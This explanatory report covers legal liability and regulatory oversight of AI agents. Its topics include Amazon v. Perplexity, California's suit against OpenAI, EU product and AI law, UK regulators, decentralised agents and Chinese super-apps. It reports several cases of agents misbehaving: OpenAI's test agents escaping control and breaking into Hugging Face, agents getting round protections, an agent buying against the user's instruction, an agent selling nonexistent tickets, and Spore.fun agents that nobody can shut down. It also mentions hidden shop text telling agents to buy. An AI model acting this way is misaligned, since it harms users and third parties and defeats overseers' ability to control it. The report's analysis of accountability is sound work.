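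On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. She barred the company from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained, Mondaq reports. In her view, a customer's permission did not replace Amazon's, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order that month while considering Perplexity's appeal.

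The appeal depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. When a customer asks the Assistant to find an item, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The browser then carries out those instructions. In its brief, quoted in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, Perplexity noted that Amazon's own expert had found no direct requests from Perplexity's servers to Amazon. Perplexity also maintained that the Assistant can't log in by itself and needs the user's further approval before it buys anything.

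At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, as Stockopedia recounts. But on 4 August, the three judges vacated (cancelled) the injunction and held that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, attributes the ruling to the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. The judges read "whoever" as a person and "access" as entering a system. They therefore found that the Assistant did not qualify because it is not a person, and that Perplexity's receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's system. The Californian claim failed for the same reason, since that statute also applies to the person who accesses a computer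 or causes the access.

The court considered two earlier cases. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, it had held a company liable under the CFAA after the company caused messages to go out on Facebook, but it had mostly assumed that the company accessed Facebook's servers. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a lower court had declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that passively collected data already on the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension, but Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the judges considered the lack of direct contact between the two companies' servers decisive. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation might have made ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

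The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence). The ruling also isn't a final verdict, because the judges were assessing Amazon's chance of success on the evidence so far. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that the outcome might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or whose provider's servers contact the website directly. Many agents run on their provider's servers, and those providers couldn't rely on the fact that helped Perplexity most. They would have another defence if the shop had invited agents in, for example by publishing an A2A agent card.

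Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and on 10 September the court refused, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the lower court. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If Amazon can show that the judges misunderstood how Comet communicates, the question of access could reopen.

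Platforms may have a stronger claim in contract than under the CFAA. The data company hiQ won a CFAA ruling against LinkedIn in 2022, then lost on contract in the same dispute and accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban. But hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, whereas Amazon has acknowledged, according to Perplexity's brief, that its Conditions of Use bind its customers and not Perplexity. Amazon would therefore need to prove something more, such as that Perplexity accepted the conditions itself or induced customers to break them.

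### Whether a tool's user pays for the damage

The judges decided only who "accesses" a computer under two anti-hacking statutes, a question that can have a single answer. Their ruling doesn't establish that users are responsible for whatever their agents do, even if an agent is the user's tool. More than one party can be liable for negligence. A car is the driver's tool, but if the brakes fail, the driver, the garage and the manufacturer may each be liable.

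The facts that protected Perplexity from the hacking claim could count against it in a negligence claim. Its servers receive the screenshot and determine the next step. If they caused the browser to press "order" on the wrong sofa, the mistake would have happened on Perplexity's servers, even though the user's computer sent the order.

Calling an agent a "tool" still creates some risk for users. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service, so a customer whose agent breaks those terms may lose her account or face a claim. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for users if Perplexity is not responsible for the access. He compares it with a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket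 brokers buy up scarce tickets. RMG appears to have helped its customers continuously, for instance by routing their requests through its own network addresses. Goldman suggests that a software company becomes the responsible party once it does enough for its users, but nobody yet knows how much it must do.

A shop will probably hold the user responsible first, because the order came from her account. She would then have to prove that someone else is liable for the loss, which is easier if one company ran the agent and kept a complete log.

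### California's suit against OpenAI

No outside user could be blamed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on these allegations.

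The complaint relies on two Californian laws. The state's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it promised secure test environments and constant monitoring. Public nuisance law lets the state act against an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as clean air or a passable road. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's tests create a public nuisance by endangering anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet.

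Nuisance law lets the state act against a continuing danger without proving each victim's losses. Courts disagree on how far it extends. A California appeals court accepted a nuisance claim against former makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's supreme court rejected one against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson in 2021. California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and take away profits from practices the state calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

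OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company made the connection itself.

California had no difficulty choosing a defendant, but says it had more trouble getting evidence. In its complaint, it alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If a state with subpoena powers can struggle to get one company's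 records, a customer with a €1,900 claim can expect similar difficulty.

### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier to sue software makers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet. The previous directive, from 1985, left it unclear whether software counted. Each member state must write the new rules into its own law, so details may vary, and no court has yet applied them to an agent.

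Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a person who suffers harm has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and loss or corruption of data that she didn't use for work, so it might help if an agent deleted her family photographs. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as money lost because an agent ordered the wrong sofa.

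Claims involving complex software are usually hard to prove, and the directive makes proof easier in two ways. If a claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption. However, disclosure orders cover only evidence the defendant has, so they can't recover a log that nobody kept or one held by a firm the claimant hasn't sued.

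Several companies may be liable for the same damage. The maker of the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component. The model inside an agent probably counts as a component. Liability is joint and several, so the victim can collect the full amount from any liable company, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. If a defect in an agent's model causes €40,000 of injuries and the small firm that sold the agent is bankrupt, the model's maker may have to pay the full amount.

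Under the directive, a maker is responsible for a defective component that it built in or allowed someone else to connect. But according to the preamble, a maker does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible. A closed platform that approves every tool could therefore be liable for a faulty one, while a company whose assistant accepts any MCP server probably isn't liable for a faulty server that a user added, so the user would have to pursue the server's owner.

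Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. They usually lose the exemption if they charge for the software or require personal data in return, unless they use the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A volunteer who publishes an agent for free is therefore not liable under the directive, but a company that builds the volunteer's code into a commercial product is liable for defects in that code. Someone harmed by a free agent they installed at home may be able to sue only the company that supplies the model, and would have to show that the model itself was defective.

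### The sofa on one platform and across four firms

Suppose first that one company runs the assistant and its model, operates the woman's digital wallet, and sells the sofa. She argues that she never agreed to the purchase or the payment. The company would struggle to claim that it relied on her order in good faith, because its own systems contain her instruction to buy nothing without asking. She doesn't need to know whether the fault lay in the model, the confirmation step or the wallet, because the same company runs all three. It can probably also afford to repay the €1,900.

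Now suppose that four firms are involved. A small company runs the assistant, a larger one supplies the model, a payment firm provides the wallet as an MCP tool, and an independent shop makes the sofa. At least four things could have gone wrong:

- The model requested the order despite the instruction.
- The assistant skipped the confirmation step.
- The wallet ignored a spending limit.
- The shop's page contained hidden text telling agents to buy.

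Each explanation points to a different firm, and they can all be true at once. The shop may also be an innocent party that received a normal-looking order, cut the fabric and wants to be paid. In many legal systems, a business can hold a customer to an order if she gave the business good reason to believe she had authorised it.

Her best claim is probably against the payment firm. Under EU payment law, the firm normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and a record that somebody used her wallet doesn't necessarily prove that she agreed. But she connected the agent to the wallet, and the firm can argue that this was consent to whatever the agent bought. The firm also never received her instruction to ask first. A delegation record limiting the agent to comparing prices would help her a great deal, if the wallet had checked it.

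| | One closed platform | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Whom she claims from | The platform, whichever step failed | The payment firm first, then whichever firm she can show was responsible |
| Ability to pay | Usually good | Probably good for the payment firm and model supplier, less certain for the others |
| Who has her instruction | The platform | The assistant company, and perhaps the model supplier |
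| Proof of the cause | One company's logs, without needing to identify the faulty part | Logs from up to four firms, which may blame one another |
| Danger of lost or altered evidence | One company holds everything | Each firm holds a part, and the parts can contradict a false account |

Few people would hire an expert to compare four sets of logs over a €1,900 loss. Closed platforms have an advantage for small losses because the person harmed has one place to complain and the company can settle without working out what happened.

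The advantage can be larger for physical injuries. Suppose the driver with the counterfeit brake pads lives in Ireland and the pads come from outside the EU. The directive lets him claim against an importer or the maker's EU representative. If neither exists, he can claim against the business that stored and shipped the pads, which on the closed platform is the platform itself. In the open version, his agent found a foreign seller over A2A, and the seller may have posted the pads directly. He might then have to argue that the assistant was defective because it relied on the word "genuine", which would be much harder to prove.

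### When the terms return the loss to the user

A single wealthy defendant is less useful if the user has already agreed not to hold it responsible. The owner of a closed platform writes the terms for the assistant, the wallet and the shop. Suppose the terms make the user responsible for everything her agent buys and cap the company's liability at a year's fees. On a €10-a-month plan, she could recover at most €120 of her €1,900. The terms may also require private arbitration, which American courts often enforce, and ban customers from suing as a group.

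Sellers of standalone agents use disclaimers too. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details "while disclaiming any responsibility for data security". Amazon was preparing to sue a competitor, so this is a hostile reading of the terms. But in the four-firm version, the woman may have accepted separate terms from the assistant company, the payment firm and the shop, each placing responsibility on the other firms.

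The law limits what contract terms can do, especially in Europe. Under EU consumer law, unfair terms in standard contracts don't bind consumers. Companies also can't use a contract to avoid liability under the Product Liability Directive or to remove a consumer's right to a refund for an unauthorised payment. Business customers have much less protection. Terms don't normally bind people who never accepted them, so if a driver hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the platform regardless of what the driver agreed to.

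A closed platform could also promise more than the law requires, for example by refunding every purchase its agent makes against instructions. A single company can price such a promise more easily, since it can measure how often its own agent makes mistakes and fix the causes. A company in the four-firm chain that made the same promise would also have to cover mistakes made by the other three.

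## Whom a regulator can reach, and what they can stop

A customer who dislikes an agent's terms can usually only refuse them, but a regulator may be able to get them changed. Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026. The CMA (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority, announced the same day that Meta had made its terms and conditions fairer to consumers after several weeks of talks. Whether an authority could do the same with another agent depends on four tests:

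- Identification: the authority can find out who is behind the agent.
- Jurisdiction: the law gives the authority power over that person or company.
- Information: the authority can get the records it needs from them.
- Control: they are able to change or stop the agent, and the authority can make them do it.

### Meta's Muse in the UK

Four British regulators share responsibility for personal agents. The CMA enforces consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial services, the Information Commission (ICO) enforces data protection law, and Ofcom regulates communications. They work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint DRCF statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (30 October 2026), sets out how existing law applies to these agents.

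Muse easily passes the identification test, since Meta told the CMA about its plans before the launch. Other companies may have been less forthcoming. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) published a letter from the four regulators to the Chancellor and other ministers. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". The quoted sentence names no company, so it can't be taken as a criticism of Meta.

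The regulators also have clear jurisdiction over most of what Muse does. The CMA applies the same consumer law to agents as to any other product. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, it warns businesses that "if an AI agent does something illegal, you will be responsible". It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) likewise holds companies responsible for their agents under consumer law.

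A financial regulator's jurisdiction over an AI agent depends on what the agent does. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers technology companies and social media platforms as well as banks. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, lists payment services, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may need the FCA's authorisation. The maker of an agent that explains how mortgages work may not need authorisation, but might need it once the agent starts arranging them. Calling the company a technology provider makes no difference, and the FCA says it will intervene against unauthorised services if necessary, according to Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*. An update can therefore bring a product into the FCA's remit after launch.

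The information test is harder to judge. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says Meta has committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, so that the ICO can examine the technology and users' feedback as the product develops. The ICO can also demand information by formal notice, which gives Meta a reason to cooperate. But a regulator has to know what to ask for, and the CMA points out that suppliers of agents will always know far more about their products than customers do. Suppliers will probably always know far more than regulators, too.

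The ICO had already made enquiries with Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests in which agents got round protections and reached outside systems. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, notes that the ICO had found nobody in breach. The ICO also acknowledged that the way companies train large models makes it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law, and it has raised the problem with the government. A regulator can therefore have jurisdiction over a company without a rule it can practically enforce.

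Meta's new terms show that it will change something when a regulator asks. The CMA did not publish the old and new wording, so outsiders can't tell how much customers gained. Rewriting a contract is also much easier than making an agent reliably ask before it spends money, and none of the regulators announced that Meta had changed how Muse behaves.

Meta could presumably switch off a faulty feature for every British user at once. This gives regulators a powerful remedy, but they may hesitate to use it. If an agent with two million users wrongly cancels 500 insurance policies, shutting it down would prevent more wrongful cancellations but disrupt everyone else who uses it. An order to disable only insurance cancellations would be more proportionate, if the company can separate that feature from the rest.

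### An individual abroad

Suppose a man outside Britain runs an open-source agent on his own laptop. He set it up to resell festival tickets and has barely looked at it since. The agent finds that it can advertise tickets it doesn't have, and 300 people in Britain pay £80 each and receive nothing.

The buyers' card payments probably lead to an account in the trader's name, so the CMA could identify him. If he took payment in cryptocurrency, the CMA might find only a wallet address. British consumer law can apply to a foreign trader who targets British customers, so the CMA may have jurisdiction. But a fine would have little effect if he has no money in Britain and no court in his own country will collect it.

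His agent's logs are on his laptop, which British officials have no power to search. They would need help from the local authorities, who may have more urgent cases than £24,000 of missing tickets. He may have deleted the logs by the time anyone asks for them.

The man could stop the agent in seconds by closing the laptop, but the control test fails because the CMA can't compel him to do it. If he had sold the same tickets through an agent on a large platform, the CMA could have asked the platform to remove him without needing his cooperation.

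### When nobody can be found, or nobody can stop it

An agent on decentralised infrastructure may present a different problem. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) distinguishes two ways regulation can fail. In an accountability gap, the authority can't identify anyone responsible for the system. In an incapacitation gap, it can identify someone, but that person can't alter or stop the system. Either gap can exist without the other. For example, an anonymous operator may still be able to shut the system down, while a well-known developer may have given up all control over it.

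Hu and Rong describe six layers at which control can spread: the model, its training, the computers it runs on, the harness (the software that turns a model into an agent), the agent's identity and its ownership. An agent might use an open-weight model that its maker can't recall and run on computers rented through an automated market. It might also hold its own cryptocurrency and operate from a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't inspect. Hu and Rong argue that partial decentralisation at several layers can add up to a system that no single intervention can govern.

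Hu and Rong's main example is Spore.fun, an experiment whose agents issue their own digital tokens and use the proceeds to pay for computing. When the market value of an agent's tokens crosses a threshold, the agent creates offspring with slightly different settings. Hu and Rong report five generations and say the people who launched the first agents can't inspect them, seize their funds or shut them down.

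Spore.fun shows that someone can build such a system, but it is one experiment, and much of the evidence comes from Hu and Rong's own earlier study. Its agents also depend on other people to buy their tokens and supply computers. If the price of an agent's tokens collapses, the agent can't pay for computing and stops, whatever its code allows. Most agents are far less decentralised than this. The man with the festival tickets owns the laptop, and his agent creates neither gap because he can be identified and can switch it off, although he is outside the CMA's reach.

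An incapacitation gap can also exist temporarily inside a company, as it did when OpenAI needed more than a week to find and shut down every version of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI controlled the machines, so it could keep looking.

### Tornado Cash

The closest legal precedent for an agent that nobody can switch off is Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency hard to trace. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as one ether, into a shared pool and receives a secret code. Later, anyone with the code can withdraw the same amount to a new address. Because many people have deposited identical amounts, an observer can't easily match a withdrawal to a deposit. The pools are smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, which is a shared ledger kept by thousands of computers. In 2020, the developers permanently gave up the power to change the main pools.

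The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled for them. The sanctions law let the Treasury block foreigners' "property", and the judges held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts were nobody's property because no one could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

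Courts had less trouble reaching the developers, though the pools kept working while the cases went on. In 2024, a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

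Hu and Rong correctly conclude that punishment had no effect on Tornado Cash's running code, but they also cite research showing that the sanctions sharply reduced the amount of money passing through it. Companies around Tornado Cash had complied with the sanctions. For example, Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze its coins at the sanctioned addresses, and GitHub temporarily took down the project's code. Regulators often don't need to stop a program completely. Making it inconvenient for most people may prevent much of the harm, although determined criminals will put up with more inconvenience than ordinary users.

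The appeals court's ruling may protect less than it seems to, because it interpreted only one sanctions law and concerned contracts that nobody could change. A developer who can still update an agent has control over it, and a regulator could order that developer to act.

### Building the rules into the protocol

Hu and Rong propose regulating decentralised agents through the systems they run on. They compare this to a barrier down the middle of a road, which stops a car whether or not its driver knows the traffic laws. A network could, for instance, refuse to run an agent that lacks a cryptographic proof of some required property, limit how much computing an agent can use, or require agents to expose certain information to inspectors. The law would then apply to the people who design the network, so nobody would have to find each agent's operator.

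Such barriers can work well for simple rules that a computer can check. A payment network could reject any payment above £200 that lacks a person's approval, though the rule would need to account for an agent splitting a £1,000 payment into five. Many important rules can't be written this way. No network can reliably check whether an advertisement misleads people, or whether the festival tickets exist.

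The barrier also has to be somewhere the agent can't avoid. In April 2022, Tornado Cash's developers began blocking sanctioned addresses on the website that most people used to reach the pools. The pools themselves had no such block, so anyone with some technical skill could use them directly. If the developers had built the check into the pools before giving up control, it would have been much harder to evade. But anyone could still have copied the published code, removed the check and started a new pool. An agent can avoid a network's rules by moving to a network without them, unless it needs to use that particular one.

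The proposal also makes mistakes in the rules difficult to handle. If nobody can change the rules, an error is permanent, and the incapacitation gap applies to the regulation as well as to the agent. If someone can change them, that person or committee holds a power similar to a platform owner's. Hu and Rong recognise this danger and say protocol rules must satisfy legitimacy, transparency, contestability (people can challenge the rules) and non-domination (nobody holds arbitrary power over others). But an anonymous agent's victims may live in 40 countries, and it is unclear which of their governments should approve the rules or hear a challenge.

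Tornado Cash suggests that regulators can control much of what happens on decentralised AI systems through laws directed at the companies that deal with them. Hu and Rong therefore overstate the limits of law when they say that it can't reach pseudonymous actors and that only the protocol has direct regulatory effect on decentralised AI. Protocol rules are most promising as a supplement for agents that have few dealings with such companies.

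### The companies an open agent depends on

An agent without a central owner usually still needs a model, a computer, money and accounts. Many of the companies that supply these have offices or customers in the regulator's country. The table lists what each can and can't stop.

| Company | What it can stop | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted model | The agent's requests to that model | The agent, if its operator switches to another provider or runs an open-weight model |
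| Cloud or hosting firm | Anything running on its machines | Copies elsewhere, including on home computers |
| Bank or payment firm | Payments through the firm, and sometimes withdrawals from an account it holds | Payments through other firms or in cryptocurrency |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | Exchange of the agent's coins for ordinary money at that firm | Transfers between private wallets |
| Issuer of a digital dollar | Use of its own coins, which it can freeze | Use of other coins |
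| Online shop, email service or social network | The agent's account and activity there | Activity on other services |
| Directory of add-ons | New downloads of a harmful add-on | Copies that people have already installed |

Which company a regulator can most usefully approach depends on the harm. The ticket-selling agent can't profit without a payment firm, so freezing the agent's account would stop the fraud and might save some of the buyers' money. Freezing an account would have done nothing about MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, because it wasn't selling anything. GitHub and the agent's model providers could have done more in that case.

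The FCA's guidance gives British banks and payment firms part of the job of overseeing AI agents. Albu reports that the regulator wants firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what its customer has consented to and what it may do. The FCA has also asked them to consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a digital wallet it controls. A bank that refuses such payments could limit an agent whose operator is unknown to the FCA.

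This approach is slower and less precise than instructing a platform. An operator who uses three model providers can move to the second when the first bans him, so a regulator may have to contact all three at once. Each company also sees only part of what the agent does. A hosting firm may be unable to tell a fraudulent ticket seller from an honest one whose supplier let it down. If the firm shuts down a shared server, it may cut off unrelated customers. The shutdown could also destroy the logs, so a regulator should ask the firm to preserve a copy first.

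In Britain, a court can similarly order a company other than the offender to remove website material that breaks consumer law or to restrict access to it. The CMA could therefore seek an order against the host of the festival-ticket site even though the site's owner is out of reach.

### Supervisory powers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is designed to meet the jurisdiction test by covering systems based on where people use them. It applies to a foreign company that puts an AI system on the EU market, and to a foreign business that uses one elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. To help with identification, non-EU makers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative in the EU, as must non-EU makers of general-purpose models, which are suited to many different tasks and include the models behind most agents. Makers of free, open-source general-purpose models are exempt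 unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

National authorities supervise most AI systems. They can demand a high-risk system's documentation and the data its maker used to train and test it. They can also see its source code if other checks prove insufficient. If an authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act, it can order the responsible company to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country.

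The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand information from a model's maker, test the model, and require the maker to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine the maker up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers fit closed platforms best. If one company makes both an agent and the general-purpose model inside it, the AI Office can supervise both. If a small firm builds a recruitment agent on another company's model, a national authority supervises the agent and may lack information about the model. The authority can ask the AI Office to get it, which adds a step to the investigation. If an agent connects to tools in several countries, more authorities may have to cooperate.

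A company can recall an agent that runs on its own servers by updating it or switching it off. The maker of an open-weight model can remove the download from its website, but it can't delete the copies people already have. In the case of the agent that sold festival tickets, an order to the model's maker might prevent new downloads without affecting the copy on the man's laptop.

### Senator Warner's draft bill

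In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed giving agents access to large platforms in return for closer supervision. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) reported on 29 June that he was still drafting the legislation. His office's summary of the draft, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), describes a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission. Registered agents would have to act loyally towards their users, protect their data and show other services that they had valid authorisation. Certain large platforms would have to give agents secure access, and users could change agents without losing that access. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would identify open protocols and common methods of authentication.

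The registry could help the FTC identify agents' makers and control their products. A maker would have a commercial reason to register, since registration could give its agent access to platforms like Facebook Marketplace. The FTC could respond to abuse by quickly curtailing the product, and if that ended the agent's right of access, the maker could lose much of its business. The FTC might not need to reach the maker's own machines, because the large platforms could refuse the agent entry.

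But agents can use many websites through an ordinary browser, without registering or identifying themselves. The registry would do little about these agents unless platforms could detect and block them. It could also favour companies that can afford the paperwork, which would undermine the bill's aim of helping start-ups compete. The summary leaves open who would register an open-source agent that thousands of people run at home. If each user had to register, most probably wouldn't bother. If the developer registered once instead, the FTC would have the name of a developer who doesn't control any of the copies.

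## Super-apps: supervision through one company

Senator Warner's draft would give the FTC leverage over agents through the large platforms they would connect to. China has used large platforms this way for years, and the best-known example is WeChat, the super-app for messaging, payments and other companies' services. Its owner, Tencent, reports more than 1.4 billion monthly users across WeChat and Weixin, the version for mainland China.

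Most of the outside services are mini-programs, small apps that open inside WeChat without a separate download. Suppose a man orders noodles through a restaurant's mini-program, which the restaurant supplied and Tencent reviewed before release. When he opens it, WeChat gives the restaurant a code that stands for his account, so he doesn't need a new password. He pays ¥28 through WeChat Pay, and the restaurant starts cooking.

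The argument for supervising agents through a company like Tencent has four premises:

1. Every action passes through the company.
2. The company can understand what it sees.
3. The state can compel the company to hand over records and stop an activity.
4. The company has reason to comply.

If all four are true, an authority can trace an agent, inspect its records and switch it off by dealing with one company.

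### Names behind the accounts

Chinese law makes companies collect identities before anything goes wrong. Since 2013, phone companies have had to record each new customer's identity. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires messaging services to verify users' identities too, and WeChat does this largely through phone numbers.

In 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) extended its filing system for websites to apps and mini-programs. A developer must file its legal identity and the internet addresses it uses, and a platform may not carry an unfiled program. Existing programs had until the end of March 2024 to comply.

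Under China's E-Commerce Law of 2019, shopping platforms must also verify sellers' names, addresses and licences, and keep records of each transaction for at least three years. Rules from 2021 extend these duties to social networks that also provide shop space, ordering and payment. If the brakes in the brake-pad case failed four months after the purchase, an investigator in China could still expect to find a record of the sale and identify the seller, but the law doesn't require a record of why an agent chose those pads.

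Criminals get round identity checks by using accounts that other people registered, so tracing the account leads to the wrong person, as it does when someone uses a copied key. China's 2022 law against online fraud bans people from selling or lending phone cards, bank accounts and payment accounts, which suggests the trade was common.

### What Tencent sees of an order

Tencent knows that the man in Chengdu opened the restaurant's mini-program and paid ¥28. But the order, including his request for no peanuts, may go directly from his phone to the restaurant's server. If the kitchen uses peanuts anyway, WeChat's payment record won't show whose mistake it was.

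In 2019, a court in Hangzhou ruled in a copyright case against a mini-program developer and Tencent. The disputed material was on the developer's server, where Tencent couldn't delete it. Tencent could only have removed the whole mini-program, and the court did not hold it liable. A super-app can therefore control which mini-programs it admits without seeing everything they do, and an agent that works through a mini-program may leave some of its records with the developer.

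Even when Tencent sees an action such as a payment, it may not be able to tell whether the user or the user's agent took it. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in November 2026 that apps had been relatively easy to regulate because somebody could decide whether to list them. Agents keep changing and call other agents, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible. His remarks appear in 东方财富网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), a repost of an article from the state-run People's Daily Online.

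### Orders to platforms

The Chinese record is strongest as evidence that the state can compel companies to act. In July 2021, days after the taxi company Didi listed its shares in New York, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, ordered app stores to remove its app. WeChat and the payment app Alipay also closed Didi's mini-programs to new users. Existing users could still book rides, but the CAC had cut Didi off from new customers without touching Didi's own computers.

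Official figures show many smaller interventions. The CAC reported that in 2024 it and its local offices called in 11,159 websites and platforms for talks, took down 200 apps and acted against 40 mini-programs. The regulator's own account of these cases is the only one, and it doesn't include how many violations officials missed or how many of their decisions were mistaken. Since WeChat has millions of mini-programs, Tencent probably does most of the policing under its own rules.

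Companies have good reason to obey a regulator with this much power, but they can obey narrowly. For years, WeChat stopped its users from opening links to Taobao, the shopping site of Tencent's rival Alibaba. In September 2021, MIIT called in Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and others and told them to stop blocking one another's links by 17 September. On the deadline, Tencent began letting users open rivals' links in one-to-one chats. It started opening group chats to shopping links that November. Taobao did not make WeChat Pay generally available at checkout until September 2024.

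The ministry gave its instruction at a closed meeting, so outsiders had to judge compliance by which links worked. A blocked link is easy to test, but it would be much harder to tell whether a platform had fully complied with an order to investigate its own agent.

### ByteDance's agent enters other companies' apps

On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced Doubao, a phone agent it had built into the Nubia M153 with the phone maker ZTE. The user states a goal, and the agent carries it out across several apps. It does this by simulating taps on the screen, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025). Like the browser agents described earlier, it could therefore use services whose owners had never agreed to connect to it.

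Within days, WeChat was logging Doubao's users out and warning them of "an abnormality in the login environment", according to *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025). Banking apps also blocked the agent. *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (Caixin Global, 2025) lists Taobao and Alipay among the apps that reportedly barred or restricted the phone's users. Tencent denied targeting Doubao, and its representative suggested that the agent had triggered WeChat's existing security controls.

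According to Lawfare, the banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. If a bank can't tell that an agent made a transfer, it can't apply special limits to agents or record which agent acted, so it can only block the phone or accept the risk.

The blocks also protected valuable businesses. If Doubao chooses where to buy lunch, ByteDance gains influence over customers who would otherwise browse Meituan or Taobao. Lawfare quotes Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, as saying the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". The security problem and the commercial motive can both be real, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to a block.

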